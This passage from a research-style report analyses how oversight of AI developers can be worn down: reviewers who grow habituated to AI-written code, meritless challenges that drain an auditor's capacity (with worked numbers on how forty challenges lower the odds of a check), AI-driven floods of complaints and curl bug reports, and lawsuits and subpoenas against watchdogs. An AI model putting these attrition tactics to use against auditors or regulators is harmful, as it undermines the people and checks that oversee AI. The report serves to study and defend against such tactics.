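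Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a slower change in real software projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, they followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers also left about a fifth fewer comments by the end. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload fit this pattern best, but they did not measure the code's quality and cannot rule out that the agents improved.

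Professional inspectors seem to hold up better. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food safety inspections and found that inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, or about 12% fewer at the fifth than at the first. They cited another 5% fewer when an inspection risked running past the end of their usual workday. According to a further analysis, the decline over the day was not simply due to inspectors leaving the cleaner places until last.

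They also cited more violations just after visiting a place that had many. If auditors react similarly, answering a run of empty challenges might leave them less suspicious of the next file, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Who shares the gain

When an auditor checks fewer files, every violator benefits, but only the attacker pays. In the main example this hardly matters, because the developer's own gain is ten times its cost. It matters more for small violations. If each is worth $5,000, forty challenges bring each violator $1,000 and cost $2,000, so no violator would file them alone. Together, ten violators could gain $10,000, but each would prefer the others to pay.

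Criminal defendants in the United States have the same problem. A prosecutor lacks the resources to take everyone to trial, so if all defendants refused to plead guilty, many would escape charges or get lenient sentences. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2009), in *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, argue that defendants can rarely organize such a refusal. The prosecutor can also time and target her offers so that accepting one is in a defendant's interest even though it hurts the other defendants.

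A shared fund could solve the problem for violators. In 2015 the author Charles Murray proposed a "Madison Fund" of a couple of hundred million dollars to defend people who were guilty of breaking regulations he considered pointless. The aim was "to overload the enforcement capacity of the regulatory agencies", he said in an interview reported in TheBlaze's *Harvard scholar says this is how you prevent the enforcement of stupid…* (2015). The fund might also compensate people for their penalties, according to *By the People*, the Federalist Society's review of Murray's book. A trade association could run a similar fund for AI developers. The largest developers may not need a fund, since a company with many of the files under review would keep much of the gain.

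Other violators can help the attacker. Mark Kleiman, who studied crime policy, wrote in *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) that offenders "find safety in numbers". When offenses increase but enforcement capacity stays fixed, each offender faces less risk, which encourages more offenses.

The auditor could face the same spiral if following up on a violation takes extra work. Suppose each follow-up takes another 10 hours. Her remaining 600 hours would cover 60 clean files, but only about 50 files if a fifth of them contained violations. The chance that she checks any particular file would then fall from 30% to 25%, even if the attacker spent no more money.

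### How the defender can respond

Adding capacity is an expensive way to counter attrition. To check 100 files again, the auditor needs another 400 hours, which cost $40,000 at $100 an hour. That undoes $2,000 worth of challenges, and the developer can file forty more. Adding capacity works better against delay. With 9.5 cases arriving a day, raising capacity from 10 to 12 cases a day cuts the average time per case from two days to less than half a day. The attacker could restore the two-day average by filing two more challenges a day, for $100 a day.

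Checking high-risk files first costs less. Suppose 50 of the 200 files look risky and the auditor always checks those before picking others at random. The table shows what forty challenges would then be worth to a developer with a $100,000 violation.

| How the auditor chooses | Chance of a check before the attack | Chance after | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 30% | $18,000 |
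| Risky files first, violation in a risky file | 100% | 100% | −$2,000 |
| Risky files first, violation in a safe-looking file | 33% | 7% | about $24,700 |

The attack is a waste of money if the violation is in a risky file, but it is more effective than before if the violation is in a file that looks safe, because all the lost time comes out of checks on those files. So the value of priorities depends on how well the auditor can judge risk and how easily developers can make a bad file look safe. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models this problem for auditors of database access, who face far more alerts than they can inspect. The attackers in its model know the auditor's priorities and adapt to them, so the auditor has to anticipate that response when setting priorities.

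Kleiman recommends concentrating enforcement on particular offenses or offenders and announcing this in advance. Once those violations become rare, the enforcer can move on to the next target. For example, an auditor could announce that she will check every file on leaks of medical records, even if she has to drop other work. Challenges would then no longer help a developer hide such a leak, but they could still help hide other kinds of violations.

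Repeated losses may also draw attention to the attacker. If the only possible gain from meritless challenges is a lower chance of detection, a developer with clean files has no reason to file forty of them. The challenges are therefore some evidence of a hidden violation, and the auditor can respond by checking the developer's own file. If the auditor were certain to do so, the developer would lose the $50,000 it could have expected without the attack, plus the $2,000 it spent. In this example, the attack stops being profitable once the developer thinks the chance of such a check is more than about one in four.

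This works less well when the auditor can't tell who is behind a challenge, or when the developer has nothing to hide and only wants delay. It could also discourage honest developers from objecting, since some sincere objections fail and could lead to an extra inspection. Responding to a long record of baseless challenges, rather than to one or two losses, would reduce that risk.

Tougher penalties may not be available. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* notes that the law cannot punish some kinds of avoidance, such as a zealous defense in a criminal case, and finds that deterring the other kinds does not necessarily reduce avoidance overall. For example, a developer that can no longer get away with deleting records might spend more on objections.

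## Have complaint and reporting channels been flooded, and was it deliberate?

Many offices have faced a surge of submissions that take little effort to produce since language models became common. In most recorded cases, the people responsible seem to have wanted an answer rather than to wear anyone down.

The widest survey comes from Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They collected 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of surges in demand for a government service that somebody had publicly linked to AI. They started with 13 areas of government in 12 countries, ranging from courts and benefits to regulatory complaints. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. Further model calls looked for evidence on nearly all of them, and a human reviewer made the final choice. A case had to meet three criteria:

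1. There is a plausible, specific way for AI to make the service cheaper to use, such as drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
2. Official statements or another good source show a change in demand that fits this explanation. A rising count alone is not enough.
3. The government or a reputable outside source attributes the change to AI.

Fewer than one candidate in twenty met all three, and the third criterion excluded the most.

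Of the 84 cases, 50 (60%) involved more requests and 76 (90%) involved more complex ones. Both were true of 42 cases, so volume rose without complexity in only eight. In 87% of cases, people used a language model to write legal-sounding text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages, and limiting the number of filings per person would do little about letters that long.

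The 90% figure probably overstates how often complexity is the problem, because officials can recognize machine-written prose, but an extra request sent through a short web form looks like any other. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

They also state that their method can't show whether AI caused the flooding or estimate how common flooding is. Only 25 of the cases have yearly counts, and some of those counts began rising before ChatGPT's release in 2022. They argue for taking the cases seriously mainly because any other explanation would require many separate officials and publications to have made the same mistake. That argument has some force, but an overloaded office can easily blame AI, and officials in different countries read much the same news. There is little doubt about the basic mechanism, since people often make more requests when asking gets easier. They cite a Boston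 app for requesting city services that increased reports by 33% without language models.

Schmitz and colleagues describe most cases as ordinary users acting in good faith. Some individuals acted in bad faith, such as Brazilians who applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. That is fraud, which succeeds only if the office believes the certificate, so the applicant gains nothing from making the office check it. A few cases involved organized campaigns that filed masses of freedom-of-information requests or challenges to voters' registrations. These come closest to nuisance attacks, because an office may have to process each filing whatever its merits.

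Objections to property tax valuations in the Netherlands are harder to classify. Intermediary firms collected fees on them, and a reform later ended some of those fees. These firms have little reason to care how much work their objections create for a municipality, but they do not profit from that work either.

Schmitz and colleagues' description of the cases as "mostly good faith" is their own judgment. They give no count of good-faith and bad-faith cases, and the fields they recorded for each case don't include motive. They judge the strain so far to be moderate, with overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets. Governments have responded in just over half the cases, usually in small ways.

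### Complaints to regulators

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the clearest example of a flooded regulator that also oversees AI. Several large technology companies have their European base in Ireland, and the commission regulates how they use personal data to train AI models. In 2025 it opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data for this purpose.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the 11,091 it received in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The commissioners wrote that many complainants had used AI, "adding to the volume and complexity of the documentation presented". The commission concluded 11,734 cases, only 12% more than the year before. New cases exceeded concluded ones by about 4,400, compared with about 600 in 2024. The commission's funding rose by less than 4%.

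The 45% rise doesn't measure AI's effect, because the Data Protection Commission counts some requests for advice as cases and doesn't report how many cases involved AI. But the rise has continued. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reported that the commission was heading for 20,000 cases in 2026, and that some people had pasted their chatbot prompts and the replies into the complaint form. The commissioners asked complainants to "submit something short and to the point". People who leave their prompts in are probably not running a careful campaign against the regulator.

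It is unclear whether the surge has reduced the commission's enforcement. In the auditor example, every challenge took time away from checking files, but the commission has separate teams for complaints and for large inquiries. It issued four final decisions in large inquiries in 2025, including a €530 million fine against TikTok. The separation protects the inquiries for now but makes complainants wait longer, and the commissioners could still come under pressure to move staff from inquiries to complaints.

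Complaints rose more steeply at the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. It received 555 in 2024 and 2,725 in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. The supervisor linked the rise to automated and AI-based tools. Most of the complaints were inadmissible, and the increase came from complaints about companies, national authorities and international organizations, which suggests that chatbots had sent people to the wrong office. Rejecting such a complaint is fairly quick, so the workload probably grew much less than the number of complaints.

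Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026, according to *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026). Chen attributes the rise to ordinary people using AI, not to bad actors. This account comes from a news site rather than the bureau, so it deserves less weight than the Irish figures.

Complaints often rise for other reasons too. The Property Ombudsman, which handles disputes with property businesses in the UK, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI as one cause, alongside housing reform and people's greater awareness of their rights. Nobody could separate the effects of these causes by looking only at the totals.

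### The curl project

The most detailed record of a flooded reporting channel comes from curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. It has perhaps thirty billion installations and is maintained by a small team. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw, and the team, like an AI developer that accepts reports about its models, cannot safely ignore any report.

curl began paying for valid reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a platform that manages such programs. For years the team confirmed more than 15% of reports as real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Many of the bad reports were what programmers call AI slop, meaning text that a language model produced and nobody checked. Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week* for December 20, 2025, counted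 twelve HackerOne reports in the past week, none of them confirmed, and he felt he had done nothing else but handle security reports. The next week's email mentioned a report of 736 lines.

Curl stopped paying bug bounties on January 31, 2026. The project said the rewards had tempted people to invent flaws "in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Even these reports were not nuisance attacks, because an invented flaw earned money only if the team accepted it.

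If money had been the main cause, the number of reports should have fallen. Instead, it rose, and the reports got better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and the confirmed share had returned to 15–16%. He no longer considered slop a problem. Nearly every reporter now used AI, mostly to good effect.

The end of the bounty may have driven away people who made things up, but better AI tools probably explain more of the change. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects saw the same trend, people from more than two dozen projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, said they did. Curl's decision to stop paying is unlikely to have improved the reports that Firefox received. However, the poll was informal, and people who hadn't seen the trend may not have answered.

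Stenberg (2026) reports in *The pressure* that by May 2026, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate and double the 2025 rate. On May 14 it got eighteen in 24 hours. He noted in *Daniel's week* for May 18, 2026 that this many would have taken two months to arrive two years earlier.

The table shows a rough workload based on these figures, scaled so that curl received 100 reports in 2024. It uses the midpoint of "four to five times" and treats the confirmed share as 15%, 5% and 15%.

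| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 100 | 225 | 450 |
| Reports read per confirmed flaw | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Confirmed flaws | 15 | 11 | 68 |
| Reports that were not vulnerabilities | 85 | 214 | 382 |

In 2025 the team read about twenty reports for every real flaw it found. By spring 2026 it was back to seven, but the team was receiving more reports of real flaws and almost 80% more reports that turned out not to be vulnerabilities than in 2025. Many of the latter were still useful, since about 43% of the year's reports described an ordinary bug.

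Confirmed flaws had increased about sixfold, and these take the most work. For each one, the team has to write a fix, work out which versions of curl are affected, publish a detailed advisory and stay in touch with the reporter. In *The pressure*, Stenberg described spending almost all his days on this. His wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

No law requires the maintainers to answer the reports. Stenberg wrote that they could ignore them but feel responsible for software on so many devices. The CVE program, which gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifying number, also puts some formal pressure on them. curl can assign these numbers itself, but a reporter can appeal if curl refuses to assign one.

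One reporter disputed the curl team's decision on a bug that arose only with a web address beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. MITRE, which handled the dispute, asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026. According to Stenberg, the team sent virtually the same answer each time. MITRE then ruled in curl's favor. The reporter may have been sincere, but resolving this one weak claim took more than four months.

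### A month without reports

In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from July 1 until August 3. Customers with paid support contracts kept their service, but everyone else had to wait, even in an emergency.

Stenberg recounted in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to reviewing new features and fixing documentation, work the reports had crowded out. The CVE program's rules require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such case came up. Nobody bought a support contract to get around the pause. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had taken advantage of the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had.

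The team had expected a pile of saved-up reports in August, but it did not come. The first week brought seven reports and one confirmed flaw, according to *Daniel's week* for August 8, 2026. Stenberg had called a week in April with the same numbers "another intense week", but after the spring, the August week felt like a lull.

The lull was short. By early September the team had paused its assessments again to get a release out, and it then faced an "extensive queue", mostly from the security company Aisle (*Daniel's week*, September 5, 2026). A pause gives tired reviewers some rest but doesn't reduce the supply of reports. Pausing is also easier for a software project than for a regulator with a legal duty to accept complaints.

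Ignoring the reports would be dangerous because a team that only skims them might miss a serious flaw. On September 15, curl received a report of a flaw that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The flaw was one of 22 vulnerabilities fixed in that release and only the third since 2021 that the project had rated high in severity (Stenberg, 2026, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*).

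An employee of the AI company Anthropic had found that flaw with OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security problems. curl enrolled in the service in October and on November 5 received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backward: following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. There were nine reports for each confirmed vulnerability, though 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing. Eleven of the bugs were still outstanding when Stenberg wrote. He may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

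The team had asked for the reports and most were accurate, but the well-meaning sender still submitted more than the team could quickly handle. By then the project had started asking people to file less serious flaws in public, hoping outsiders would share the work. Stenberg called this part of a "survival strategy" and added that it might not be the last step.

### Would anyone notice an attack?

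These cases show that submissions that take little effort to produce can exhaust reviewers. There is much less evidence that attackers already exploit this at scale, mainly the few organized campaigns that Schmitz and colleagues found. None of the regulators described here has said that companies were behind its surge, and nothing in curl's history suggests that anyone tried to keep its team too busy to find a particular flaw.

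But a deliberate attack would be hard to detect. According to Stenberg, most people who report a flaw to curl have never contacted the project before, and many use pseudonyms. If one person used twenty of those names, the reports could look much like everyone else's. Complaints to a regulator usually carry a name, but a company could encourage real customers to complain about a rival, and each complaint might be sincere. The lack of known attacks is therefore only modest evidence that there have been none.

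The surge of honest submissions also makes an attack easier, because an overseer who is already near capacity needs only a few extra cases to fall far behind. The Irish commission was well past that point in 2025. The surge also makes an attack harder to detect. A sudden batch of forty long objections would have looked suspicious in 2020, but a regulator that gets hundreds of long, machine-written complaints a week has little reason to single out those forty, and if it treated them as hostile, it would have to treat many honest people the same way.

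A channel for flaws in AI models would probably be harder to run than curl's. Stenberg asks reporters for a script that reproduces the problem, and if curl's documentation already describes the behavior, it usually isn't a vulnerability. A language model may answer differently each time, and reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer was harmful. A large AI developer could make up for this with more staff and its own models, but an independent group collecting reports about every developer's models would get the same difficult reports, quite possibly with a team no bigger than curl's.

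## Can lawsuits and subpoenas drain the organizations that scrutinize AI companies?

Yes, at least one watchdog has lost much of its staff while defending itself in court. Media Matters for America, a liberal nonprofit that monitors the media, incurred about $15 million in legal fees over 20 months, according to a New York Times report quoted in Legal Insurrection's *‘Media Matters’ Barely Hanging on*. The fees covered federal and state investigations as well as lawsuits by Elon Musk's social network X, so the lawsuits alone cost less. The fees averaged $750,000 a month, enough to pay the auditor in the earlier example for almost two years.

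X was a social media company when it filed those suits, and it merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, only in 2025. There is less evidence about AI developers, and most of it concerns subpoenas that OpenAI sent to its critics.

### Why outside critics are exposed

Outside critics, academic researchers and small auditors rarely have lawyers on staff or much money in reserve. Much of the expense of a US civil case comes from discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Whoever receives a request normally pays to search its own records, and its lawyers have to read the documents before releasing them.

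Suppose a research group has $400,000 in the bank and a company sues it for $5 million. A full defense would almost certainly succeed, but it would cost $1 million. Unlike Rosenberg and Shavell's defendant, this group cannot afford that, so it has to settle, find a donor or a free lawyer, or close. Its strong case helps only if a judge considers it before the $400,000 runs out.

The group is also a poor target for a damages suit, since the company could collect at most $400,000. That doesn't prove bad faith, because a company might sue mainly to get a false report withdrawn.

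A SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) is meant to burden people for speaking or acting on a public issue, rather than to win. It is a nuisance attack that succeeds by wearing down its target or deterring other critics. Judges cannot observe a plaintiff's purpose directly, so anti-SLAPP laws mostly have them assess the claim instead.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and a party to a lawsuit can send one to outsiders. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its founding mission. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode, an AI safety nonprofit, in early August 2025. One was addressed to the organization and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin.

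Calvin, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #15*, says a sheriff's deputy came to his door at dinnertime. OpenAI wanted, among other things, all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI developers. Encode had worked on the bill and criticized OpenAI's restructuring plan. Calvin believes OpenAI used Musk's suit as a "pretext" to intimidate its critics, and he denies that Musk is involved with Encode.

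The Midas Project, which had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history, received a subpoena later that month. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee. Johnston said the demand was nearly identical to the one sent to Encode, and that it covered communications with journalists and lawmakers.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said publicly that OpenAI subpoenaed Encode because it had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit and OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He called delivery by a sheriff standard procedure and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only submitted comments on aligning it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, also said the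 aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

These reasons fit what OpenAI had already argued in court. In its counterclaims against Musk that April, it alleged that he had "made it his project to take down OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2025). If OpenAI believed that, it had an ordinary legal reason to ask who was funding critics of its restructuring.

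The reason is weaker for the request about SB 53, since Musk's suit was about OpenAI's mission and structure, not state regulation. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that at least seven nonprofits said they received subpoenas, and that six of them had no part in the suit. Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation denied receiving money from Musk. But lawyers often start with broad requests and narrow them in negotiation, so breadth alone does not show that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

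The costs are poorly documented. Particle News lists insurance denials and legal slowdowns among the consequences, but it is a news aggregator, and its summary does not give amounts or identify which group suffered which loss. Losing insurance would matter a lot if it happened, because the group would have to pay for its own defense in the next lawsuit, even if it handed over no documents in this one.

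Federal court rules give subpoena recipients some protection. A recipient can object in writing to a subpoena for documents, usually within 14 days, and the sender must then ask a judge to enforce it. The sender must also take reasonable steps to avoid undue burden, and a judge can penalize a sender who doesn't. After an objection, the sender has to spend money next, which weakens a nuisance threat in Rasmusen's analysis. A one-person nonprofit would probably still want a lawyer to write the objection. Anti-SLAPP laws generally do not help, because they let courts dismiss claims, and a subpoena is not a claim against its recipient.

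Musk's suit was weeks from trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026).

### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that reports on hate speech and falsehoods online. X sued it in the summer of 2023, alleging that it had gathered data without permission, including by scraping (collecting posts automatically). X claimed that this broke its terms of service and a federal computer-fraud law.

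CCDH asked the court to strike the suit under California's anti-SLAPP statute, which requires the defendant to show first that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning, or the judge strikes the claim.

Judge Charles Breyer ruled for CCDH in March 2024. At the first step, he found that the claims arose from newsgathering and writing, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses lawsuit by X against nonprofit anti-hate speech organization* (2024). The contract claims failed largely because X complained about scraping but sought damages for revenue it said it lost when advertisers read CCDH's reports and stopped buying ads. Breyer struck the contract and tort claims under the statute and dismissed the computer-fraud claim separately because X had not adequately alleged a loss, according to HackerNoon's *Court Strikes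 Breach of Contract Claims by Musk-Led X*.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike*, Breyer also wrote that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He based this on X's own complaint, not on how much the suit cost CCDH.

X disputes that reading. On appeal, it argues that the judge wrongly turned its "vanilla breach of contract" claim for economic losses into a defamation claim (MLex, *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case*, 2024). It also argues that CCDH is an activist organization that took and manipulated X's data to harm its business, and that this isn't newsgathering (MediaPost, *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*). The first argument has some merit, since a company can have a real interest in stopping scraping regardless of what the scraper publishes.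 X's case would have been stronger if it had shown losses from the scraping itself, such as the cost of repairing a system.

The appeal judges seemed unconvinced by X's claims at a hearing apparently held on September 30, 2026. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

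### X's suits against Media Matters

In November 2023 Media Matters reported that ads for major brands had appeared on X beside pro-Nazi posts. Several large advertisers stopped advertising on the platform. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued in Texas that month. X's foreign subsidiaries sued in Ireland and Singapore.

X alleges that Media Matters manufactured the result by following only fringe accounts and large advertisers, then repeatedly refreshing the page until it saw 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as a normal user, according to Saleem in *The “Thermonuclear Lawsuit” Lobbed By Elon Musk’s X Against Media Matters*. Even by X's account, the ads did appear beside such posts. The dispute is mostly about whether the article misled readers about how often ordinary users saw those pairings. Media Matters calls the suit "frivolous" and an attempt to bully critics into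 silence.

Texas federal judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case in August 2024. He held that a defendant who targets Texas companies can expect to be sued there (Fortune, 2024) and that X had properly stated its claims. Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling gives little indication of whether X can prove them, though it suggests that the claims are not legally hopeless.

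Unlike CCDH, Media Matters could not use an anti-SLAPP motion to end its case early. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, Musk avoided such a motion by filing in federal court in Texas, because the federal appeals court there has held that Texas's anti-SLAPP law does not apply in federal court. The case went to discovery, and the two sides fought over X's requests for years. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the dispute, argued that courts should strictly limit demands for information about an organization's associations, since disclosure can deter people from supporting it. In April 2026 a judge ordered Media Matters to hand over employee lists and information on its editorial process, as Brewer (2026) reported in *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*. X plausibly needs the editorial material, because a company suing for business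 disparagement generally has to prove malice.

Media Matters also tried to move the litigation to California. In September 2025, the Texas judge again refused to transfer the main case, as Koenig (2025) reported in *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*. Under X's terms of service, disputes belong in San Francisco courts, and in its own suit Media Matters (2025) called the three cases over the same conduct "abusive". A California judge ordered X to stop pursuing the Irish case, but an appeals court sided with X in December 2025 because Media Matters had litigated in Ireland for more than a year before raising the point, according to Reason (2025).

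By March 2025, Media Matters said that the suits had cost it millions of dollars and led to more than a dozen layoffs. According to the group's complaint (Allyn, 2025), its reporter Eric Hananoki wrote 16 reports critical of Musk and X in the ten months before the litigation and had written none since. Later that year Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reported that the group had cut its staff in half. *Media Matters’ Musk Mayhem* (Darcy, 2026) reported further layoffs in 2026.

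Investigations by Texas, Missouri and the FTC added to the damage X's suits did to Media Matters. Courts temporarily blocked all three investigations as likely retaliation for its speech. The FTC withdrew its demand for documents in April 2026, according to *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) from the ACLU of D.C., which filed a brief supporting Media Matters. Nobody has worked out how much of the damage came from the investigations and how much from X.

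In settlement talks, X demanded a full retraction, Media Matters' assets and the group's dissolution, according to The Advocate. In a classic nuisance suit, the plaintiff demands slightly less than a defense would cost, but these terms gave Media Matters little reason to accept. They fit a plaintiff who wants to shut a critic down, but also one who sincerely thinks the critic owes it more than the critic owns.

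### Lawsuits against state laws

Companies also sue to block laws that regulate them. Defending a statute costs a state money, but the company often has a serious legal argument.

In 2024 California passed AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label certain deceptive election content, including AI-generated deepfakes. X challenged the law, and in August 2025 a federal court permanently blocked it under Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California has appealed, and eleven outside briefs support the challengers, according to X's law firm, Cahill (2026).

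X has had mixed results challenging laws that require platforms to disclose how they moderate content. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of one such law in California on First Amendment grounds, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. In August 2026 a judge dismissed X's suit against a similar New York law, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X* (2026). Neither law is specific to AI, but both require the kind of transparency that AI laws often do. Because courts disagreed about such similar laws, it is hard to call the losing challenge a nuisance.

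The threat of a lawsuit can weaken oversight. A legislature might drop a sound bill to avoid the cost of defending it in court, and an auditor might drop a finding for the same reason.

### How to tell a nuisance claim from a serious one

One useful test for a nuisance suit is whether the plaintiff would still sue if the defense cost nothing. In the AB 2655 case, X almost certainly would, because it wants to stop having to obey the law and gains nothing from California's legal bills.

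The Media Matters litigation is a mixed case. X says a misleading article drove away major advertisers, and it could want compensation for that even if defending the suit cost Media Matters nothing. The extra suits in Ireland and Singapore are harder to justify, because they concern the same conduct and each requires its own lawyers. They resemble the earlier case of a rival who splits one sound finding into thirty reports. X could reply that its foreign subsidiaries lost advertisers in their own markets, so whether the extra suits are justified depends partly on whether those losses were separate.

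A dismissal does not prove that a lawsuit was a nuisance attack, since honest plaintiffs lose too. It may also come too late to help the defendant. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argues that one suit had already censored researchers by the time it was dismissed, though this is the opinion of an openly critical commentator.

### The EU directive and California's statute

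The EU adopted its anti-SLAPP law, Directive 2024/1069, in April 2024. The table compares it with the California statute that CCDH used.

| | EU directive | California statute |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Civil and commercial cases over public participation that cross borders (Articles 2, 4 and 5) | State-law claims arising from speech or petitioning on a public issue |
| Early dismissal | Courts can dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim, and the claimant has to substantiate it (Articles 11 and 12) | The judge strikes the claim unless the plaintiff shows a probability of winning |
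| Burden in the meantime | Courts must handle the request quickly (Article 7) | Discovery normally stops in state court |
| Security for costs | Courts can make the claimant put up money for the defendant's costs (Article 10) | None |
| Legal fees | Courts can order an abusive claimant to pay the defendant's full fees, unless they are excessive (Article 14) | A defendant who wins the motion is entitled to fees |
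| Penalties | Penalties or equally effective measures against abusive claimants (Article 15) | None |

The directive offers more remedies, but its test for early dismissal is harder for a defendant to meet, because a claim can be unlikely to succeed without being manifestly unfounded. X's contract claims against CCDH might have been an example, since the law on scraping is unsettled.

The tougher remedies apply only to abusive proceedings, which Article 4 defines as those that pursue unfounded claims mainly to prevent, restrict or punish public participation. It lists signs of abuse, including excessive claims, multiple suits over similar matters, intimidation and bad-faith delay. The Media Matters litigation shows at least one of these signs, multiple suits, but a court would still have to find the claims at least partly unfounded.

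Under Article 5 of the directive, a case counts as cross-border unless both parties live or are based in the same country as the court and everything else relevant is there too. An Irish subsidiary's suit in Ireland against an American nonprofit would qualify. A German developer's suit against a German researcher over a purely German matter would not, unless Germany chose to go further than the directive requires.

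Two articles cover lawsuits filed outside the EU, which matters because many large AI developers are American. If a developer brought an abusive suit in Texas against a research group in Berlin, German courts would have to refuse to enforce the Texas judgment (Article 16), and the group could claim its costs and losses at home (Article 17). However, the group would have to pay for its Texas defense first, and Germany may make it wait until the Texas case is over to file that claim.

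Member states had until May 7, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Malta did so in 2024. If a state is late, a critic generally cannot rely on the directive against a company, because EU directives bind governments rather than private parties.

X's two American suits give a rough idea of how much time early dismissal can save. X sued CCDH and Media Matters about four months apart, both over reports that had put off advertisers. The court dismissed the CCDH suit in about eight months, while Media Matters was still fighting over documents after 29 months. The claims and judges were different, so the anti-SLAPP statute may not explain the whole gap. Even with the early dismissal, CCDH has had to pay lawyers for more than two years of appeal.

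California's protection has also become slightly weaker in federal court. Defendants who lost an anti-SLAPP motion there could once appeal immediately, but an October 2025 ruling ended that right, according to Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal* (2025). A critic whose motion fails may now have to go through discovery and trial before an appeals court reviews the ruling. The change helps plaintiffs with sound claims, who no longer have to wait for that appeal.

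## What does it cost to defend a market used for oversight?

In theory, traders can profit from defending a market by correcting a manipulated price. In practice, the cost of defense depends on how much money the traders have and which trades the market cancels.

A prediction market lets people bet on an event by trading shares that pay $1 if it happens. If the shares trade at 40 cents, the traders as a group think the chance is about 40%. In an oversight market, a regulator or other overseer uses this price to make a decision. Suppose a regulator cannot audit every AI model, so it opens a market on each one. A share pays $1 if an audit finds a serious safety failure, and the regulator orders the audit if the average price over ten days is at least 30 cents. An overseer could also use a similar market to approve a deployment when traders think a serious accident is unlikely enough. Researchers,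 rivals and former employees could trade on what they know. A developer with something to hide would try to keep the audit market's price below 30 cents.

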